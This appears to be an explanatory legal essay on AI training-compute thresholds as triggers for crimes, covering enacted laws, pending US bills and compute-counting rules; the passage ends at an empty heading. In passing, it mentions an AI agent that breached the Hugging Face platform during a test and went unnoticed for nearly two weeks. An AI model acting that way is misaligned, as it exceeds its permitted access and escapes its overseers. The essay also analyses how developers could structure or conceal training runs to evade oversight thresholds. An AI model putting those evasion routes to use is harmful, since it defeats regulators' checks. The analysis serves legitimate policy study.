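# Compute and Capability Thresholds as Criminal Triggers: Evasion, Structuring and Obsolescence

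## What a threshold offence is, and the AI thresholds in law today

A threshold offence is a crime that a person can commit only above a fixed line, or only by breaching a duty that applies once the line is crossed. For example, a driver over the drink-driving limit commits the offence and a driver just under it does not, regardless of how well either drives. Other thresholds only determine who has a duty. In many countries, a company above a certain size must have its accounts audited, and its directors are liable for skipping the audit, not for running a large company.

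AI laws usually set the threshold as an amount of computation. The European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws with duties that begin when training a model takes 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic steps, and recent bills would make breaches of similar duties punishable by prison. Whether such an offence could work depends on what the number measures and how easily a developer can stay under it.

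### A run that stops one per cent short

The statutes of California, New York and Illinois apply to a "frontier model", which means a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they leave no discretion near that threshold. A developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations has therefore done nothing wrong under them. The same amount of compute is almost ten times the EU threshold of 10^25.

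Two of the American texts can treat a developer that planned to stop there more favourably than one that meant to go further. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" the qualifying amount of computing power. A developer that set out for 2 × 10^26 and turned back at 9.9 × 10^25 arguably meets this definition, because it intended to cross the line when it began. Its lawyer would reply that a frontier model is one that "was trained" above the line, and that no such model ever existed. A developer that planned all along to stop short is not covered on either reading. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's words; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures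 Act* leaves out the reference to intention.

Which of the two readings is correct matters little in a civil scheme where most duties begin only when the developer releases the model, but it could decide a prosecution that carries a prison term.

### How training uses computation

Whether the answer *should* change for a developer that stopped on purpose depends on what the missing one per cent represents. A model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) arranged in a fixed pattern (its architecture). Training runs data through the model and adjusts the numbers so that its outputs improve. A language model's first large run, called pre-training, is mostly practice at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Then, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, in which the model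 attempts tasks and the score on each attempt guides the next adjustment.

One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take about 530,000 of these chips. With 20,000, it would take half a year, and longer in practice, because chips in real training runs do not keep running at their rated speed.

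Post-training could push the developer in the opening case over the threshold, because the three state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. For a pre-training run of 9.9 × 10^25, an extra 1% brings the total to 9.999 × 10^25, still just under the threshold, while an extra 14% brings it to about 1.13 × 10^26. A developer that finishes its first run 1% short therefore has almost no room for the further training needed to turn the model into a product. The estimate dates from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the higher figure is safer to plan by.

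The same paper cites estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If those estimates are roughly right, two models trained with nearly the same amount of compute can have very different capabilities.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the American figure of 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure had already appeared in state bills.

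The appeal of a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before starting it and count it afterwards. An outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms without naming them. California's SB 53 reflects some of these advantages. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether a person can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. Knowing in advance matters most for a criminal statute, because people should be able to find out whether conduct is an offence before they engage in it, and a test of what the finished model can do comes too late for that.

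A compute threshold is justified only if compute is related to danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in a training run and the model's error on its training objective, and lower error has tended to bring broader abilities. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is the best available first filter. They were responding partly to Hooker (2024), who doubted that compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly go out of date.

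The Institute for Law & AI points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A legal definition based on compute can therefore stop tracking risk, especially once developers have a reason to keep the figure below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. Some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it dangerous, and they argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. European legislators were also cautious. The recital (explanatory preamble) in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and the threshold as an initial figure, to be adjusted over time.

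So the best argument for the compute threshold supports using it to decide whom the authorities should look at. It lends some support to an offence of hiding from them, but very little to an offence of training a large model.

### Avoidance, evasion, structuring and obsolescence

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's conduct so that a rule does not apply. A developer that deliberately stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations avoids the duties.

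Evasion is escaping a rule that applies, by concealment or a prohibited arrangement. If a rule applies above 10^26 operations, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 and kept records showing 9.9 × 10^25 would be evading it.

Structuring is dividing one activity into parts so that none of them reaches a legal threshold. Compute structuring applies this to training, for example by training one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each. It is evasion if the law adds the parts together or forbids the division, and avoidance if the law does neither.

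Obsolescence happens when changes in methods and hardware make a threshold a poorer measure of whatever it was meant to track. It doesn't require bad faith. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a model trained with 10^25 operations will have the abilities that worried lawmakers at 10^26.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court accepted that a taxpayer may reduce her tax by any means the law permits, and that wanting to pay less does not count against her. It still ruled against Mrs Gregory, who had set up a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days, because this was not a corporate reorganisation of the kind the statute described, whatever the paperwork looked like. The case is only an analogy for a criminal statute, but it suggests asking whether the developer really stopped. A developer has stopped if it ends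 a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and accepts the model that much computation produces, but not if it resumes the run three days later under a subsidiary's name.

On that test, stopping short of the threshold on purpose should not make the developer a wrongdoer. Using less compute generally means a less capable model, so a developer that stays below the threshold is to some extent doing what it encourages. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is as dangerous as one trained with 10.1 × 10^25, but the same is true of models just either side of any threshold, including one redrawn at 9 × 10^25. If models just below the threshold are dangerous, the legislature should move it or add a second test. Punishing the motive would leave an identical model lawful if its developer had stopped there because it ran out of money.

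The state laws would make evasion hard to detect, because a developer that undercounts its compute does not have to file the total with California, New York or Illinois. California's transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and several other items, but not the number of training operations. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements that cover names, addresses, owners and contacts.

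### The thresholds enacted so far

California's law is the only one of the three state laws already in effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 produced the present text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51* page follows the AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The Korean figure comes from the government's notice of a draft decree, as described in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

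| Law and start date | Line | Main duties it starts | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (these duties since August 2025) | More than 10^25 operations; a presumption the provider may contest | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Administrative fine, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission; Heim and Koessler |
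| California SB 53 (1 January 2026) | More than 10^26 | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents. With revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework | Civil, up to $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 | As in California. With revenue above $500 million, also file a disclosure statement | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | New York State Senate |
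| Illinois SB 315 (1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | More than 10^26 | As in New York. With revenue above $500 million, also an independent audit every year | As in New York | Illinois General Assembly |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (22 January 2026) | At least 10^26 (draft decree) | Risk-management plan; user protection over the system's life cycle; reporting | Administrative fine, up to 30 million won, for disobeying a corrective order | Cooley |

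The two maximum fines outside the United States come from the Acts as their legislatures passed them in 2024. Article 101 of the EU Act requires that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so even this administrative penalty has a mental element.

The European threshold is lower than the American ones and also works differently. A model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but the provider may contest the resulting classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In the three American states, coverage depends on the number alone, so a weak model at 1.1 × 10^26 is covered while a highly capable one at 9.9 × 10^25 is not.

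The state laws also have a revenue threshold, which matters more for punishment than the compute threshold. Developers of any size must produce the transparency report and the incident reports, but the main penalty clause in each of the three statutes applies only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains above 10^26 and publishes nothing has broken the law but cannot be penalised under that clause. A drafter who borrows these definitions for an offence should decide whether to keep that gap.

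South Korea's number is the least certain of the five. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that under the draft a system had to reach a compute threshold of 10^26 and also meet criteria set by public notice. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would finalise the decree largely as drafted. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) describes the signed version as containing little beyond commencement dates, a repeal and transitional rules. Korean decrees usually put these in supplementary provisions at the end, so the entry most likely covers only that part. Anyone relying on the figure should still check Presidential Decree No. 36053 itself.

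None of these five laws makes it a crime to cross a training-compute threshold. The three state statutes attach no criminal penalty to any of their AI duties, but they leave other law in place, so a developer that lied to investors about a model could still face an ordinary fraud charge. The most prominent federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, also relies on civil penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan discussion draft that also uses a 10^26 threshold, with fines of up to $1 million per violation and each day counting as a separate violation. Laws other than these five may make crossing a compute threshold a crime.

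New York and Illinois come closest to a threshold offence, because from January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. A legislature could create a threshold offence by replacing the $1,000 daily civil penalty with a criminal one, but it would first have to fix the wording. The penalty clause applies to any person who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither statute defines. An agency imposing a civil penalty can probably read the term as "frontier model", but a criminal court that found it ambiguous would have reason to read it in the defendant's favour.

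## Choosing what crossing the line should trigger

A legislature that wants a prison term behind a threshold must first decide what the accused will have done wrong. American bills since 2024 contain four answers:

- Crossing the line is the crime. This is a ban.
- Crossing the line brings a duty, such as registering a model or submitting it for testing, and the crime is failing in that duty.
- Crossing the line obliges someone to sign a certificate, and the crime is signing a false one.
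- Crossing the line allows an official to issue an order to the developer, and the crime is disobeying the order.

In a ban, crossing the line is the central element of the offence, meaning the main fact a prosecutor must prove to get a conviction. Nothing the developer does afterwards can undo the crossing. In the other designs, the line determines who owes a duty, and a developer that has crossed it commits no crime as long as it does what the law then requires. The prosecutor may still have to prove the crossing to show that the duty applied, but the crime is breaching the duty rather than building the model.

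### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems, which the sponsors define by capability rather than compute, and halt "advanced AI development" until a new federal department writes safety rules. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the penalties cover any person or entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" either prohibition. A person would face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or barring it from business. Most American companies get their charters from a state, so a federal statute would have to spell out how a court could impose that penalty.

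The range of possible defendants is very wide. A prosecutor could charge the engineer who starts the run, the executive who approves it and perhaps a cloud company that knowingly supplies the chips. Because the penalties cover attempts, a failed run could also lead to charges.

In ordinary speech, "circumvent" covers both concealing a prohibited run, which is among the clearest cases for punishment, and merely avoiding the ban, such as by designing a model to fall outside the definition. A drafter should define the word or drop it, since the attempt clause already reaches people who try to break the ban and fail.

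The sponsors compare the sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair on length, and if anything modest, since federal law allows up to 20 years for helping a terrorist power's nuclear programme and requires at least 25 for knowingly taking part in making an atomic weapon without authority. The analogy is weaker on how the offence is defined. Nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident, but a developer could train a model for ordinary commercial reasons and discover only in testing that it has crossed a capability line.

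The bill also draws a less noticed line for the pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, defines superintelligence but not "advanced AI". The definition of advanced AI would matter sooner for existing companies, because it would decide which of them must stop work at once. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, adds that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment after the pause, and that the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases". So for systems below superintelligence, the bill would impose a temporary ban and then a duty to obtain approval.

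### A duty to submit to testing

U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) in December 2024, and it lapsed with that Congress a few weeks later. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry and cyber operations. Developers would have had to test these models for weapons-related risks and notify a new Commerce Department office before deploying them. The Under Secretary heading the office would have had 90 days to review each model and the power to prohibit its deployment.

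In AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), section 9 provides up to 10 years in prison, but only for knowingly deploying a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. Every other breach, including failing to submit a model for testing or deploying one without telling anyone, carries a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The bill would have rewarded developers for not giving notice. Suppose that two developers have equally dangerous models. The first gives notice, the Under Secretary prohibits its model, and its executives risk 10 years in prison if they release it anyway. The second gives no notice. The Under Secretary could begin a review only after receiving a notice, and could prohibit a model only after a review, so the second developer would have no prohibition to breach. It would risk the daily fine and a court order obtained by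 the Attorney General, but its executives would not risk prison under the bill. A drafter could close the gap by also making it an offence to knowingly deploy a covered model without notice or before the review has ended.

The definition also covers a model only if it "is accessible to users in the United States", but the review is supposed to happen before release, when no outside user has access. A court applying civil penalties might interpret the definition to include unreleased models, but a criminal court would find that harder, for the reason given earlier about ambiguous terms. The prison term also applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could have gone on using a prohibited model internally without committing the offence.

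The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S.2938, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would impose civil penalties and creates no crime. Developers above 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy their systems otherwise. According to Congress Docket, the programme would give Congress empirical data as AI approaches human-level capabilities. The bill as introduced sets a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no prison term.

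So neither Senate bill would imprison someone merely for failing to register or submit a model. The criminal version of the New York or Illinois disclosure statement suggested earlier would be a clear example of an offense based on failing to file. The defendants would be the company that failed to file and any officer who knowingly let it operate without filing. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company was above the threshold and that no statement was on file. An advantage over a ban is that a developer unsure whether it has crossed the line can file anyway.

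### A certificate signed under penalty of perjury

Under California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, the criminal risk came from signing a false certification. The bill's early drafts covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models of similar performance. A developer that considered a model exempt from the bill's safety duties had to certify its reasons to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Other developers had to certify their compliance every year, and a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign.

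The threshold only determines who must produce a certificate. Anyone who signs a false certificate risks prosecution, as does anyone who gets them to sign it. An officer of a company far above 10^26 who signs an accurate statement commits no offence, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

Founders and investors objected that people could go to prison for failing to foresee what a model would do. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. That is generally right, but the objection was stronger than he allowed, because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. An officer who certifies without qualification, before training, that a model will have no hazardous capability makes such a statement. Early drafts reduced this problem by treating a developer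 that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the safety duties. Legislators removed the perjury provisions in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

A drafter reviving the idea should ask officers to certify only things they can check, such as the number of operations used, the tests run and the results. Officers asked to certify future events may commit perjury or hedge so much that the state learns nothing.

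Perjury requires a false statement, so the law also needs a separate penalty for developers that file no certificate. Because a certificate costs little, a legislature can require one well below the threshold where expensive duties start. The state laws do not require every developer above 10^25 operations to certify its total. If they did, a developer that undercounted to hide a crossing would commit perjury, while one that stayed below the higher threshold would not. Federal drafters can get much of the same effect without a certificate, because knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

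### An emergency order

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model trained with more than 10^26 operations brings its developer under reporting duties, with heavier duties for bigger companies. Breaches of those duties lead only to civil penalties, generally up to $1 million per violation per day. Even a knowingly false transparency report is a civil matter under the bill. Prison appears only in section 8, which works as follows:

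1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Secretary then serves a provisional order suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
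2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order based on a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
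4. The developer may challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The challenge does not suspend the order unless the court decides that it should.

Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. Civil penalties are higher, at up to $10 million per violation per day.

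An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone else who has actual notice of it and acts in concert with them. A cloud company that kept a suspended training job running after reading the order could therefore be liable, and so could an engineer who restarted the job. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

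Two drafting errors in the bill would matter in a prosecution. The bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by or shares control with another "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The words about acting in concert would probably cover such a subsidiary once it knew of the order, but adding "directly or" would remove the doubt. The definition of a frontier developer also refers to technical specifications in "subsection (l)", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and the threshold is in paragraph 12. Most courts would correct an error this obvious, but a criminal statute should not depend on that.

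The threshold here is a condition on the Secretary's power, and a defendant may have trouble disputing at trial whether it was met. Suppose the Secretary served a final order on a developer whose model had used only 9.5 × 10^25 operations. The developer could object on that ground in the Washington court. A person later charged with disobeying the order might not be able to, because the bill says the validity of a final order "may not be reexamined" in an enforcement action. It is unclear whether "action" includes a criminal prosecution as well as the Attorney General's civil suits.

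Provisional orders are a harder problem because, apart from constitutional claims, no court may review one until a final order exists. If a provisional order lapses without a final order, a person who disobeyed it could face a criminal trial without any court having examined its basis. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress bar defendants in a wartime price-control prosecution from challenging the rules at trial, but they had been free to contest them in another court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court required some meaningful review of an administrative decision before it could play a critical part in a conviction. The simplest fix is to let defendants contest the order at trial if they had no earlier chance to do so in court.

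A rival bill has a similar structure but creates no criminal offense. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Its threshold combines a training cost of over $100 million with a revenue test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

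### Where the two 2026 bills stand

Both bills remain proposals, and both will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, and its text is now published. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their release, which links to the text and a section-by-section summary. The release defines superintelligence differently from the one-page summary of 3 September, so anyone working on the offence should take its terms from the bill itself.

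The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan has since proposed a revision that, according to her summary of 19 November, would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The July bill would have displaced those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days after the summary that the full revised text had not appeared. The July version of section 8 is therefore the latest complete one, and the sponsors could still change its penalties.

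The Associated Press considered the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. As of 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) put their incoming majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

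### What a misplaced line costs

Any line will be in the wrong place for some models, and the cost of that depends on what the line triggers.

| Design | Line too low | Line too high | What an unsure developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | People risk prison for building harmless models | Dangerous models are lawful | Stay well below the line |
| Duty to register or test | Harmless developers file forms or wait for approval | The authorities never hear of some dangerous models | File anyway |
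| Certificate | More officers must sign, and risk prison only for lying | Dangerous developers certify nothing | Sign an accurate statement with its uncertainties |
| Emergency order | More developers are within reach, but an order still needs a finding of danger | The Secretary cannot stop a dangerous model | Carry on unless an order arrives |

The cliff at the line, meaning a sudden jump in legal consequences after a tiny change in conduct, matters much more in a ban, mostly for the reason given in the last column. Suppose a ban at 10^26 operations is punishable by 20 years in prison. (The Sanders and Casar ban uses capabilities, but a number makes the effect easier to see.) A developer that expects post-training to add 14%, the high estimate mentioned earlier, has to stop pre-training at about 8.8 × 10^25. If its count could also be 10% too low, it has to stop at about 8.0 × 10^25. The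 ban would therefore lead careful developers, but not careless ones, to give up roughly the top fifth of what the legislature meant to leave lawful.

If criminal liability depends on an emergency order, crossing the line adds almost no criminal exposure by itself. An engineer working on a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and one working on a model at 10.1 × 10^25 are in the same position, since neither can go to prison until the Secretary has served an order. The order must name the model, describe what the developer has to stop and set a timetable. Criminal exposure still jumps when the order is served, but by then the people concerned know whether it applies to them.

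The Secretary's power still has a sharp cutoff, and the public bears the risk. Section 8 does not reach a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, however alarming it may be, and the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The Kill Switch Act shows how easily a coverage rule can miss a real incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing, whereas that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A legislature could reasonably drop the compute threshold from the order power and rely on the finding of danger. The argument for keeping it is that it limits what one official can shut down.

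### The case for a ban

The best argument for a ban is that the other designs need an official to act in time. Under S.5616 someone had to review the model and prohibit it, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary must foresee the danger. The Secretary serves the president, and a president who wants to encourage superintelligence may never want an order issued. A ban applies from the day it takes effect, whoever holds office, although enforcing it still requires a prosecutor willing to bring a case.

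Timing also supports the argument. Punishing people after a catastrophe does little good if the harm is irreversible, so the law has to work before the model exists. Sanders' office notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. If a developer can miss what its own systems are doing for that long, a procedure that begins when an official notices an imminent risk could easily start too late.

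Financial penalties may not deter the largest companies, either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a top tier of developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months, or about $9 million a day. A $10 million daily penalty would roughly double the costs of the smallest company in that tier, and an executive who thought a few weeks' lead was worth billions might pay it. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, which is a reason to include prison terms. But a law can do that without a ban, as the FRONTIER Act does.

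A ban provides less certainty than it seems to. A ban on training above a set number of operations would be clear, since developers can count operations, but it would also cover harmless models. A ban on superintelligence would target the danger itself, but nobody can tell before training whether a model will cross that line. A ban alone also requires no filings, so prosecutors may learn of a prohibited run only through a leak or an accident. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, which suggests that a reliable way of detecting runs would deter developers more than a 20-year penalty.

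I would not settle the choice on deterrence, because it depends more on whether anyone should ever be allowed past the line.

If a legislature would let a careful developer proceed under supervision, a duty to obtain approval, with prison for going ahead without it, serves the same purpose as a ban and spares the developer that asks first. A ban makes sense where the legislature would refuse every applicant. Sanders and Casar take that view of superintelligence but not of advanced AI in general, so a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause followed by approvals for advanced AI are at least consistent. Even then, the ban needs a registration duty that starts well below the line, so that the authorities know which runs are approaching it.

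## Defining which computation counts, including distillation

A duty to register runs that come near a line works only if the developer and the prosecutor would reach the same total. Developing a model uses computation in many ways, and a counting rule has to include or leave out each of them:

- the first large run;
- post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning;
- runs that failed, or that the developer finished and threw away;
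- the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces;
- the training of an earlier model that the developer built on;
- the training of a teacher, meaning a model whose outputs the new model learns from.

Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and it can change the compute total more than anything else on the list. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it private. The company then uses 5 × 10^24 operations to generate training text with the teacher and 2 × 10^25 to train a student on that text.

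| What the rule counts | Total for the student | EU line (10^25) | American lines (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10^25 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Also generating the teacher's outputs | 2.5 × 10^25 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Also the teacher's training | 2.25 × 10^26 | Crossed | Crossed |

The American column covers the three state laws and the proposed FRONTIER Act, and South Korea's draft threshold is the same. The student model exceeds the European threshold however the company counts, but whether it exceeds the 10^26 threshold depends on whether the teacher's training compute is included.

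The student's status matters even though the teacher alone makes the company a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a frontier model, and this company releases only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call such a hidden teacher an "Incognito" model. The U.S. House of Representatives text would partly close this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. But a developer is "large" only if, together with its affiliates, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of around $100 million for a training run of 10^26 operations. A company could train this teacher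 for perhaps $200 million and stay well under the $1 billion spending test.

### What the existing rules count

The EU AI Act bases its threshold on the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to a recital, this means computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Counting those activities, the student's total is 2.5 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing in the Act about counting a teacher's training.

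The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply this definition. They add a rule of thumb that a company modifying someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The annex to the guidelines covers individual activities in more detail than the recital, so it is the better reference for a company near either threshold.

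The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California's SB 53 uses nearly the same sentence, but with "material modifications" instead of "substantial modification". Neither text mentions synthetic data, discarded runs or teacher models. Both introduce their lists with a form of "include", so a regulator could argue that the lists are only examples. A criminal court would probably read them narrowly.

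*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly all of a project's cost and compute, including data preparation, abandoned versions and training the teacher model. It would exempt open models and datasets that the developer gets from others for free, and work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data. The paper partly responds to 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. By the paper's account, the Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated computation and discarded branches.

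Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues take a middle position in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), an outside study for the European Commission that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's views. They would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so a rule that ignored the self-play would miss more than 99% of the computation.

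Their test excludes datasets that a developer could reuse for other models, even when a model wrote them. This departs from the recital, which lists synthetic data generation as an example of what counts. Under their test, the student's total in the example would be 2 × 10^25 if the teacher wrote ordinary text, which the company could use again, and 2.5 × 10^25 if the teacher supplied its word-by-word probabilities, because Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to generate them.

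| Use of computation | EU AI Act | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run and post-training | Counts | Counts | Counts, apart from pure safety work | Counts |
| Discarded runs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts | Does not count |
| Synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts only if tied to the model in training |
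| Earlier model built on | Probably counts | Counts | Counts, unless free and open | Probably counts |
| Teacher's training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts, unless free and open | Apparently does not count |

For a criminal offence, the Forum's exclusion of discarded runs is better than Casper and colleagues' proposal to count them. Suppose that a run of 9 × 10^25 operations fails and the developer starts again with a run of 2 × 10^25. Counting both gives 1.1 × 10^26, although the released model contains nothing from the failed run. Casper and colleagues worry that developers will train several versions and keep the best one. That does help, but choosing the best of ten similar runs usually gains much less than a single run ten times as large. A discarded run should count once the developer uses its parameters or outputs in the final model.

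A drafter can also leave out the exemption for safety work. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much computation as pre-training. If safety training is only part of that fine-tuning, exempting it would rarely change whether a model exceeds the threshold, but it would let defendants argue about the purpose of every training step.

The same study suggests that providers need not itemise techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. This is sensible in a regulatory scheme whose thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but not in an offence. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and left out 19% of them would report 9.7 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

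### Two problems in the American wording

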